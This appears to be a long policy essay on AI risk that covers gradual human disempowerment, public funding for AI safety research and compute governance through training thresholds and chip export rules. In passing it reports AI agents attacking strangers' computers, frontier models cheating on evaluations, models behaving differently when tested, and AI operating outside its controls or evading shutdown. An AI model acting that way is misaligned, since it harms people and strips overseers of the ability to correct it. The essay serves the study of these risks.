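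A takeover test, such as the hospital's shutdown drill, would give staff the practice that manual fallback requires. The test should also measure how many staff manual operation takes, how long they can keep going and how soon they restore normal service. The first tests should take place on quiet days, because a badly planned test can cause a shortage.

Supplier diversity is hard to achieve because two suppliers may have built their products on the same underlying model. Extra suppliers also cost money and give attackers more ways in, so a small clinic might be better off with one good system and a well-rehearsed fallback.

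Incident reporting does not disappear entirely, because cybersecurity rules already require companies to report attacks. The AI Act will add a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but for infrastructure its 2024 definition refers to "serious and irreversible" disruption. If a colleague had noticed the disconnected hospital line after ten minutes and restored the power, the company might not have had to report anything under either set of rules. Other power companies that use the same agent would then have had no warning.

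A study can name this risk without predicting that AI will rebel, as the OECD did in its list of priority risks. In an Australian exercise described in The Strategist, 64 experts assessed five threats. They assessed "unreliable agent actions", meaning users relying on agents that are not competent or trustworthy, separately from loss of control by AI laboratories. For each threat, between 78% and 93% of the experts rated the government's current measures inadequate.

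## The third missing risk: gradual disempowerment

An agent that attacks a stranger's computer has gone wrong, and so has an engineer who approves a bad repair plan. Gradual disempowerment needs no such failure. The argument that Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025 consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
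2. People keep these systems on course by deliberate choice and by being needed.
3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a drift in one can make the others worse.
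6. If they drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the dispute is about the third claim. A society could stop needing human work and still have elections, courts and property, and critics of the argument expect these to be enough to prevent disempowerment.

### Influence that nobody has to exercise

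Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as votes and purchases, from implicit influence, which comes from being needed. For example, a minister who wants the tax office to ruin a political opponent needs officials to open the files, invent the debts and send the bailiffs. Some of them will refuse, delay or call a newspaper. No law has to give them this power, and most never think of themselves as having it. An AI-run tax system that did exactly what the ministry ordered would remove this obstacle.

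In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. American firms therefore rely mostly on people to make their products and to buy them. If AI did the work, firms would need people less for both, and more of the economy could consist of firms selling chips, electricity and software to one another.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, this could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply will lose customers to firms that don't. The same pressure then applies to decisions, because a manager who takes two days to approve a purchase slows down a company whose competitors approve theirs in seconds.

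Culture is harder to measure. So far, ideas have spread only through people, and groups whose beliefs left them unable to feed themselves did not last long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, accepts that this limit would disappear if AI could run the economy by itself. AI systems could then write most of the news, songs and advice, and keep people company, whether or not the ideas they spread were good for anyone.

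*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms radicalised politics and shifted elections within a decade. Researchers still disagree about how large those effects were. The algorithms clearly influence what people see, but it is much less clear how much they change what people want.

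A hypothetical country shows how the mechanism works for the state. Its government taxes all income at 30%. Over twenty years, AI triples national income while wages fall by three-quarters, and the government replaces the lost wages with payments to households.

| | Today | In twenty years |
| - | - | - |
| National income | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Wages | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| Household spending | $700 billion | $900 billion |
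| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Wage tax lost in a month-long general strike, as a share of yearly revenue | 5% | 0.4% |

Today a general strike would cost the government far more than the 5%, because idle factories make no profits to tax. In twenty years the factories would keep running through a strike. The government could afford better schools and hospitals than it can now, but it would have less to lose by neglecting them. Educating a child brings in decades of tax today, but by then it would only be an expense. If AI also staffed the ministries and the police, the government would need fewer people to go along with its orders.

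*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens. These two countries illustrate disempowerment better, because their citizens have lived comfortably with little say in politics.

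Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A new source of revenue therefore doesn't have to corrupt institutions that already work. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay tax, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without their work and taxes.

The loss of human influence in one of the three systems also hastens its loss in the others. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying, and the laws they obtain speed up adoption. Workers who lose their jobs have less money for unions, parties and newspapers, which might have opposed those laws. People used to taking advice from AI may see no reason to object when officials do the same. A fix in one system can therefore fail because of the others. A tax on AI profits, for instance, needs a parliament that the owners of AI have not already won over.

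The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a related account with a more violent ending. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), many lesser harms from AI build up side by side: manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. A society might survive any one of these, but together they weaken its ability to absorb shocks until one more crisis sets off an irreversible collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose their influence without a final crisis, while everything kept working.

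### Richer, with less say

Disempowerment is relative when people's share of resources and influence shrinks, even if they live better than before, and absolute when they can no longer secure what they need to live. In the invented country, it is so far only relative. Households spend $200 billion more than they used to, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 30%, so firms have less reason to care what households want.

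Neither kind has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent" only for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A town that lets AI decide planning applications can reverse that choice while it still has planners who know the work and a council able to overrule the system, but ten years later it may have lost both.

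The usual statistics might not show any of this. GDP can rise while workers lose. Paul Krugman recalls that the economist David Ricardo reached this conclusion about machinery two centuries ago, after first taking a more favourable view. Employment figures can mislead too. If the law required a person to sign every AI decision, millions of people might have jobs signing decisions they had no time to read.

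Even falling inequality might be a bad sign. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual" economy in which AI systems come to control their own earnings, perhaps because managers give them that authority to gain market share. The AI-owned part grows quickly and the human part slowly. Inequality among people may then fall after an initial rise, because the fastest-growing fortunes no longer belong to people.

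In a hypothetical example, people own 90 units of capital, growing at 3% a year, and AI systems own 10, growing at 10%. After 50 years, people own about 395 units, more than four times their original amount, but only a quarter of the total. This future would score well in a foresight study based on human living standards and income gaps.

### Whom the AI obeys

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the process would disempower everyone only if AI were misaligned. If AI is truthful and does what its owners want, presidents and heads of AI companies can ask it where events are leading and agree to change course, since there are few of them and they have strong reasons to listen. The notes include a guess that a future in which everyone loses influence despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among people.

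Kulveit replied in the comments that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. A ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry, and the minister might do little more than sign the ministry's decisions, much as the British monarch does for the government. If the AI served the minister personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly to avoid the same fate.

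This dispute changes little for most citizens. They have lost their power whether the remaining power belongs to a few hundred owners and officials or to institutions that no one controls. In both cases, every AI system may be doing what its user asked, as in the Ottawa exercise's precipice scenario.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces a path from generally capable AI, which people may welcome, to job loss and then to loss of autonomy. It concludes that much of the risk has to be managed later, through how society adopts AI and ensures that people's needs are met.

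### What retraining can do if work loses its value

Retraining helps as long as some necessary work still requires people. In Growiec and colleagues' model, if AI can do only some essential tasks, workers move to the others, where they are scarce and earn well. Robots may also lag behind software, which would favour manual workers for a time. A clerk would then gain by retraining as an electrician. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and there is no better-paid occupation to retrain for.

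Many economists doubt that this will happen, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, since every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on cases. Kulveit's February 2026 essay *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* points out that this depends on the lawyer's hours being limited. If she could run a copy of herself for a dollar a day, she would pay the secretary no more than a dollar a day, which he couldn't live on even though he would still have a comparative advantage in typing.

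Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share reaches zero only under extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must pile up without limit and much faster than labour. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of zero, but workers' influence could weaken long before labour's share got that low. If the share fell from 60% to 30%, workers would still matter, though employers and governments would have much less to fear from a strike.

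Training people to check AI systems' work could preserve their influence as well as their income. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises an economic model in which machines do most of the work and people move into monitoring and verifying it. Someone who can find an error in an AI system's accounts, and has the authority to act on it, is still needed. However, there may be few such jobs, and they protect people's influence only if the checking is real. Training could also prepare people for work no employer would pay for, such as auditing a public AI system or running a town's services without AI. A programme that measured success only by how many graduates found work would count those courses as failures.

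### Owning the machines

If income moves from wages to capital, people could live on the returns from capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that people own the capital now and could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems ever earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. On this view, people as a whole would lose nothing, though some would gain far more than others.

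Wealth in the United States is already unequally distributed. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Patel, Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. About half of the wealth held by the poorer half is property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house adds nothing to an automated economy. On a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), US income inequality is now 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63. Trammell suggests that with full automation the US figure might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. He sees a steeply progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this, unless the rich become unusually generous.

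Growiec and colleagues argue that a tax on AI services could work at first but would eventually raise little, because in their model most income ends up with the owners of chips and robots. They favour taxing that capital and paying out the proceeds as a basic income, or giving everyone a share of the capital. People would have to be barred from selling these shares, or ownership would concentrate again.

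A single country might find either policy hard to carry out. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that imports its AI, as Britain largely does. In the model, payments for AI go abroad, and foreign owners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. They acquire almost all of it if AI becomes more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it.

Redistribution also requires the state to keep choosing it, which is in doubt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AI systems run companies with their own legal identity, answers that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit replies that the state enforces both property and taxes, so everything would depend on the state. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why that would be new, since property already depends on the state.

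Unlike governments today, the state would have lost one of its reasons to cooperate. A government that seized its citizens' savings today would also wreck the economy that funds it, but in the invented country it might not. Votes could still be enough to keep the state cooperating, as they have been in Norway. But a plan for basic income should specify what would keep the payments coming once the people who receive them have nothing to withhold. *Position* suggests passing the tax while governments still need their citizens. That makes sense, although a later parliament could repeal it. Growiec and colleagues set aside the worst case by assuming that people avoid an AI takeover.

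Some critics don't regard disempowerment as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that well-aligned AI might govern better than selfish and poorly informed people, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. A reader's comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* goes further, suggesting that AI systems may deserve to inherit the future as children do. Whether either view is right is a moral question, and people can decide it for themselves only while they still have enough influence to act on their answer.

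### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse, with society sliding towards disaster while people look on. Judging by history, people would probably resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and opponents of AI have already tried hunger strikes and poisoning its training data. Jedlička expects societies to split between people whose living depends on AI and people whom it has pushed aside. Countries would also diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to cushion job losses than the United States. Fear of advanced AI might even change its course before it arrives, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

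This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but mostly to argue that AI-equipped security forces could contain it.

They would reply that firms compete, and one that yields to its strikers may lose to one that has no workers to strike. But this pressure is uneven. It is strong for a car maker that sells abroad, while a court, a primary school or a town council has no foreign rival and could keep people in charge for as long as voters were willing to pay.

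When people resist may matter more than how strongly they feel. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed their scripts. Strikes, tax revolts and refusals to serve all work by withholding something, so they are strongest early, when the damage is hardest to see, and weaken as AI replaces the people who would take part. The remaining ways to resist are elections and violence. Resistance can also backfire. Some kings who fought their loss of power lost the rest of it as a result.

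Jedlička accepts that suppressed unrest could entrench the existing order for decades, and that disempowerment might proceed gradually for a long time before a sudden revolt. He adds possible outcomes without showing which is likely. A foresight team could use them to build scenarios that vary whether people organise while they are still needed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes leaving most of the work for later, because people will have time to understand a slow problem and better AI to help solve it. That is reasonable if people can see the signs of disempowerment and still have the means to reverse it, but both conditions would have to be checked.

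### Remedies, and what anyone has measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is to measure human influence, for example by tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI separately from wages and other capital, how many large transactions AI makes without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. The second is to limit AI's influence by requiring that people make certain critical decisions, restricting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. The third is to strengthen people's influence with faster and more representative democratic procedures and with AI delegates that argue for the interests of the people they represent.

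They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Limits on AI influence would probably need international agreement, because they put whoever adopts them first at a disadvantage. Delegates would help only if people could trust them and institutions had to listen to them. Measurement is the easiest place to begin, and would be useful even to someone who thinks the argument is wrong. Someone studying AI adoption would have no reason to propose any of the three, and would count a rule that reserves decisions for people as a barrier to adoption.

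*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large measurement of individuals handing their judgement to AI. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on the user's own values. In some, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answers word for word.

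Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle contained a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Evidence that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message the AI had written, appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a decision may never come back to mention it.

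Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, so a company that trains AI on user approval may encourage such conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, these cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

Anthropic has also studied how much freedom people give its programming agent, Claude Code. According to its summary, reposted by CFA UK, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that agents were still concentrated in programming,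 where a user can usually undo a mistake.

Neither study can show whether a society is losing influence. A person who asks AI about every private decision may still vote, strike and earn a living, while someone who has never used AI may lose their job because a company uses it and their say in local politics because a council does. To detect that loss, researchers would have to study how often officials in these institutions overrule the AI's advice, whether they could do the work without it, and whether anything changes when the public objects.

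## Public funding for AI safety research

The main reason to ask governments to fund AI safety research is that AI companies would earn nothing from much of it. For example, finding out how often officials overrule AI's advice requires paying researchers to study them, and no AI company would earn anything from the answer.

### What the money buys

Some researchers look for training methods that make a system follow its developer's or user's intentions, even on tasks too hard for a person to grade. Others build tools for observing models, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning and methods that trace its internal activity. Independent evaluators also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, caught five frontier models cheating. Social scientists study effects that no single system causes, such as job losses or the gradual loss of human influence.

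Government budgets rarely separate research on keeping AI under control from work to stop criminals and hostile states from misusing it, and a line called "AI safety" or "AI security" often pays for both. For example, the UK government opened a £5 million research fund under its AI Security Institute in March 2025 and listed both AI misuse and the protection of critical systems from failure among its topics. The totals below therefore overstate what governments spend on keeping AI under control.

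### Why a government would pay

Jones writes that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who had no part in the decision. In the earlier invented case, $1 billion of research avoids $5 billion of expected damage from a $10 trillion disaster. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most its own value, so the same research reduces its expected loss by only $500 million. It would sensibly decline to pay, although society would gain $4 billion.

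Competition further discourages companies from doing safety research. A company that publishes a safety method gives it to its rivals, but keeping the method secret leaves the rivals' systems as dangerous as before. A competitor may also release a model while the company is still checking its own.

If a study assumes that AI stays controllable, the $10 trillion disaster drops out of its calculation. Governments still have reason to fund some safety research, because AI can be misused and because other people can use the results. But the second reason also applies to research on batteries and vaccines. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) estimates that a pound of public research spending brings £8 of net benefit in the long run, whatever the subject. Apart from misuse, a ministry that assumed AI would stay controllable would have no special reason to spend that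 pound on AI safety.

### What governments spend

Britain publishes the clearest figures. In October 2025 DSIT planned £66 million for the AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. Spread over the same four years, that would raise annual funding from £60 million to an average of £90 million.

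The Budget of 28 October 2026 also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the unit will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. A government that assumed AI always stays within its controls would have no reason to set up such a unit.

The institute's funding is most fairly compared with the same department's other AI spending over the same years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's original £240 million came out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which Highways Magazine dates to 2026-27 through 2029-30. Safety and security testing therefore received 12% of the plan's funding. The other 88% includes money for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research, a fund for AI adoption in the public sector, and up to £500 million for a Sovereign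 AI Unit that backs British companies. The October 2026 package instead gave the institute twice as much new money as the Sovereign AI Fund.

Some larger figures don't belong in this comparison. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government. Part of that pays for work on DSIT's behalf, so adding it to the £2 billion could count money twice. Some of the £1.6 billion may also fund safety research. The new Edinburgh supercomputer will cost up to £750 million, but the law firm Pinsent Masons says it will serve scientists in all British universities, many of whom don't work on AI.

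The American centre is much smaller. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the federal standards agency, NIST, at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ, "up to" $10 million of this could go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) presents a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The request lists global adoption of American AI, dominance over foreign competitors, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats as purposes, but doesn't mention loss of control.

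In July the White House pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). That money is for using AI, while the centre's $28 million is one year's request for testing it, so the ratio between the two would mean little.

Canada's 2024 budget included C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute and, in the same package, C$2 billion for compute, forty times as much. Those figures predate the June 2026 strategy, which expands the institute. The European Union spreads its safety work across regulators and research programmes. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including the risk of loss of control, and announced about €1 billion to speed up AI adoption. The €9 million covers only one set of contracts,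 while the €1 billion covers a whole strategy, so the real gap is probably narrower.

### How much would be worth spending

Jones starts by comparing AI risk to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit that risk, and many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least as high as 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

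In the model, a typical person lives through one dangerous period, normally ten years, and decides how much income to give up for safety. At the end, humanity either dies out or survives. The chance of extinction after spending *x* is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−*ax*).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *a* is how effective the spending is. Because of the exponential, each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

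Jones assumes a risk of 1% (δ₀), half of which is avoidable (φ), and supposes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. An average American's remaining life after the ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying 120 by 1% and by one half gives 0.6, so people would pay up to 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate the avoidable risk. Given how quickly returns diminish, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

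The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
| - | - | - |
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
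| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the initial risk and halving the value of a life lead to the same spending, because only the product of the two affects the choice. More effective research can lower the budget below the baseline, since less money then achieves most of the risk reduction.

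The results are large mainly because a life is worth far more than a year's consumption, and governments have used such valuations for decades. The weakest input is how much risk the money removes. Nobody has measured this, so in the random runs Jones draws both effectiveness figures evenly from nearly the whole range between useless and perfect. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP across those runs, including the third of them in which it is zero. Someone who thinks safety research barely works could accept the rest of the model and still oppose the spending.

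One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, about ten thousand times the $28 million requested for the federal centre. This gap is weaker evidence of public underfunding than it appears, because Jones counts everything society gives up to lower the risk, including company spending, and doesn't say which projects would use the money.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They think it would be worth paying a tenth of consumption every year for AI safety, but their calculation assumes that this would eliminate the risk completely. The figure therefore measures how much people should value eliminating the risk, and can't show that more research would do so.

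*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help them. If those incentives were strong, the right estimate of the risk, δ₀, would be lower, perhaps low enough that the best budget would be zero.

### Would companies do it anyway?

Companies already do a great deal of safety work. Anthropic found and published most of what is known about its own models' incidents, and every developer has a commercial reason to prevent failures, since it loses customers if its assistant deletes their files. But a company can drop a voluntary programme whenever its priorities change. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. It dissolved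 the team responsible in May 2024.

Companies could also cut their own safety teams once taxpayers fund the same work. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, and using the revenue for safety research. The industry would then pay for the research, but someone outside it would choose the projects.

A company cannot independently evaluate itself, however strong its incentives. Public bodies can also lack independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in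 law and authorise its funding. Establishing it in law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop the White House from pressuring its staff.

### Side effects and shortages

Safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards safer systems. The same approach later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

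*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that cloud providers can tell training from everyday use, but that outsiders find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. In its simulations, a regulator loses little by fixing safety's share of compute before knowing how well the safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability.

A public funder can partly avoid this problem by favouring work with little commercial value. Developers have reason to pay for methods that make a product both safer and better. Research into why a model attacked a stranger, or whether its good behaviour depends on detecting that it is being tested, does less to sell products and probably adds less to capability. Even so, a developer can use almost any finding about a model's weaknesses to improve it.

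A harder objection is that safety research may lack chips rather than money, since companies also want those chips to serve customers and build stronger models. In the baseline scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab gives 5% of its compute to safety during an 18-month rush to AI that outperforms top experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the lab moves compute from customers to safety, with more of it early on, the chance falls to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would have received during those months. Early safety work helps more because it protects everything that comes later. These results come from an assumed scenario, but they concern how a company divides its compute, which public funders can't decide by awarding research grants.

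Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab shows how publicly funded research can depend on AI companies. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying up to £200 million in credits for using their models. An institute that studies loss of control needs early access to unreleased models and permission to publish its findings, which companies may be slower to give than credits.

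Skilled people are also scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more. A bigger budget would help with salaries, but a tenfold increase in a single year might mostly fund weaker projects. These shortages are a reason to raise budgets steadily while negotiating access, rather than keep funding flat at £60 million a year, which leaves little room to train anyone new.

### Research that pays even if control holds

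Governments often defend safety spending without mentioning loss of control. HM Treasury says its security package will help drive AI adoption across businesses and public services. Cass-Beggs and da Mota base their commercial argument for reliable AI on the same link between trust and adoption.

By a rough calculation, the AISI's original £60 million a year would pay for itself if it sped up AI adoption by two days. Koopman reports the Treasury's estimate, taken from the OECD, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. Britain's GDP is about £3 trillion. Using the low estimate, if more reliable systems brought the whole gain forward by one month, output would be about £1 billion a year higher while the gains were still building up (0.4% ÷ 12 × £3 trillion). Bringing it forward by two days would add just over £60 million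 a year.

Nobody has shown that the institute speeds up adoption. A finding that a popular model attacks strangers would slow adoption, at least of that model, though the finding might be worth more than the lost sales. The argument also covers only part of the research.

| Research | Pays even if control holds | Loses its reason |
| - | - | - |
| Following intentions | Fewer mistakes in today's products | Methods for systems whose work people can't judge |
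| Seeing what a model is doing | Finding faults; records for auditors | Detecting hidden aims |
| Independent evaluation | Tests of accuracy, security and misuse | Tests of whether a model evades correction or shutdown |
| Society-wide effects | Studies of jobs, skills and productivity | Studies of whether people can still overrule AI |

Buyers can also trust an AI system that isn't safe, because they can't see every fault. A funder who wanted only adoption could stop paying for safety research once buyers felt confident, starting with the research most likely to undermine that confidence.

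More reliable AI products might even worsen gradual disempowerment, because institutions hand over decisions sooner to systems that rarely fail. HM Treasury has promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare. The same researchers could count how many councils, courts and hospitals can still do their work without AI, but they would need a funder open to the conclusion that some adoption should slow down.

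## Compute governance

An independent institute can test a new model only if it knows someone is training one. Governments could find out by tracking compute, because training a frontier model requires a great many chips. Compute governance uses rules on chips, data centres and large training runs to observe or restrict AI development. Governments that never consider loss of control also regulate chips, but for other reasons.

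### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make compute governable. Large-scale training is detectable, since it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Compute is excludable, because a seller can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is also easy to measure. Finally, a few firms control key steps in making the chips.

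The supply chain for AI chips is extremely concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips go through. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips use. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore record nearly every new AI chip.

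*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its benchmark results. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago.

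### Reporting and thresholds

The mildest option is to require developers to tell the government about very large training runs. A US executive order required this for runs above 10²⁶ operations, but it is no longer in force (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). Reporting does not by itself stop a run, but it lets officials ask questions while the developer can still change course.

Lawmakers use a threshold to decide who must report. They usually count the operations that chips perform during training. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give the formula

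*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* each chip's top speed in operations per second, and *U* the share of that speed the chips actually reach.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. In its own example, the Commission takes 989 trillion operations per second as the H100's top speed and assumes that chips reach half of it. The total is

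10,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵.

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which this run passes on its 24th day. California's is 10²⁶, which the same chips would take 234 days to reach. A developer with 40,000 chips would reach California's threshold in 59 days.

Officials can check the answer with a second estimate. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For a model with 200 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens, this gives 2.5 × 10²⁵, close to the first figure. A wide gap between the two figures would suggest that the developer had left something out. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so reasonable estimates for a run close to the threshold could fall on either side of it.

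According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a capable model below the threshold. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

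California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's count of training compute includes later training that modifies the model. The bill analysed by the California Legislature (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties, according to the California State Assembly.

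### Licences and location checks

Licensing is a stronger control than reporting because it requires permission in advance. The United States uses licences mainly to control exports. Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid those controls by renting American chips over the internet from a data centre in a third country.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre serving certain foreign companies above a set capacity. The rule covers companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The capacity limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions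 of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

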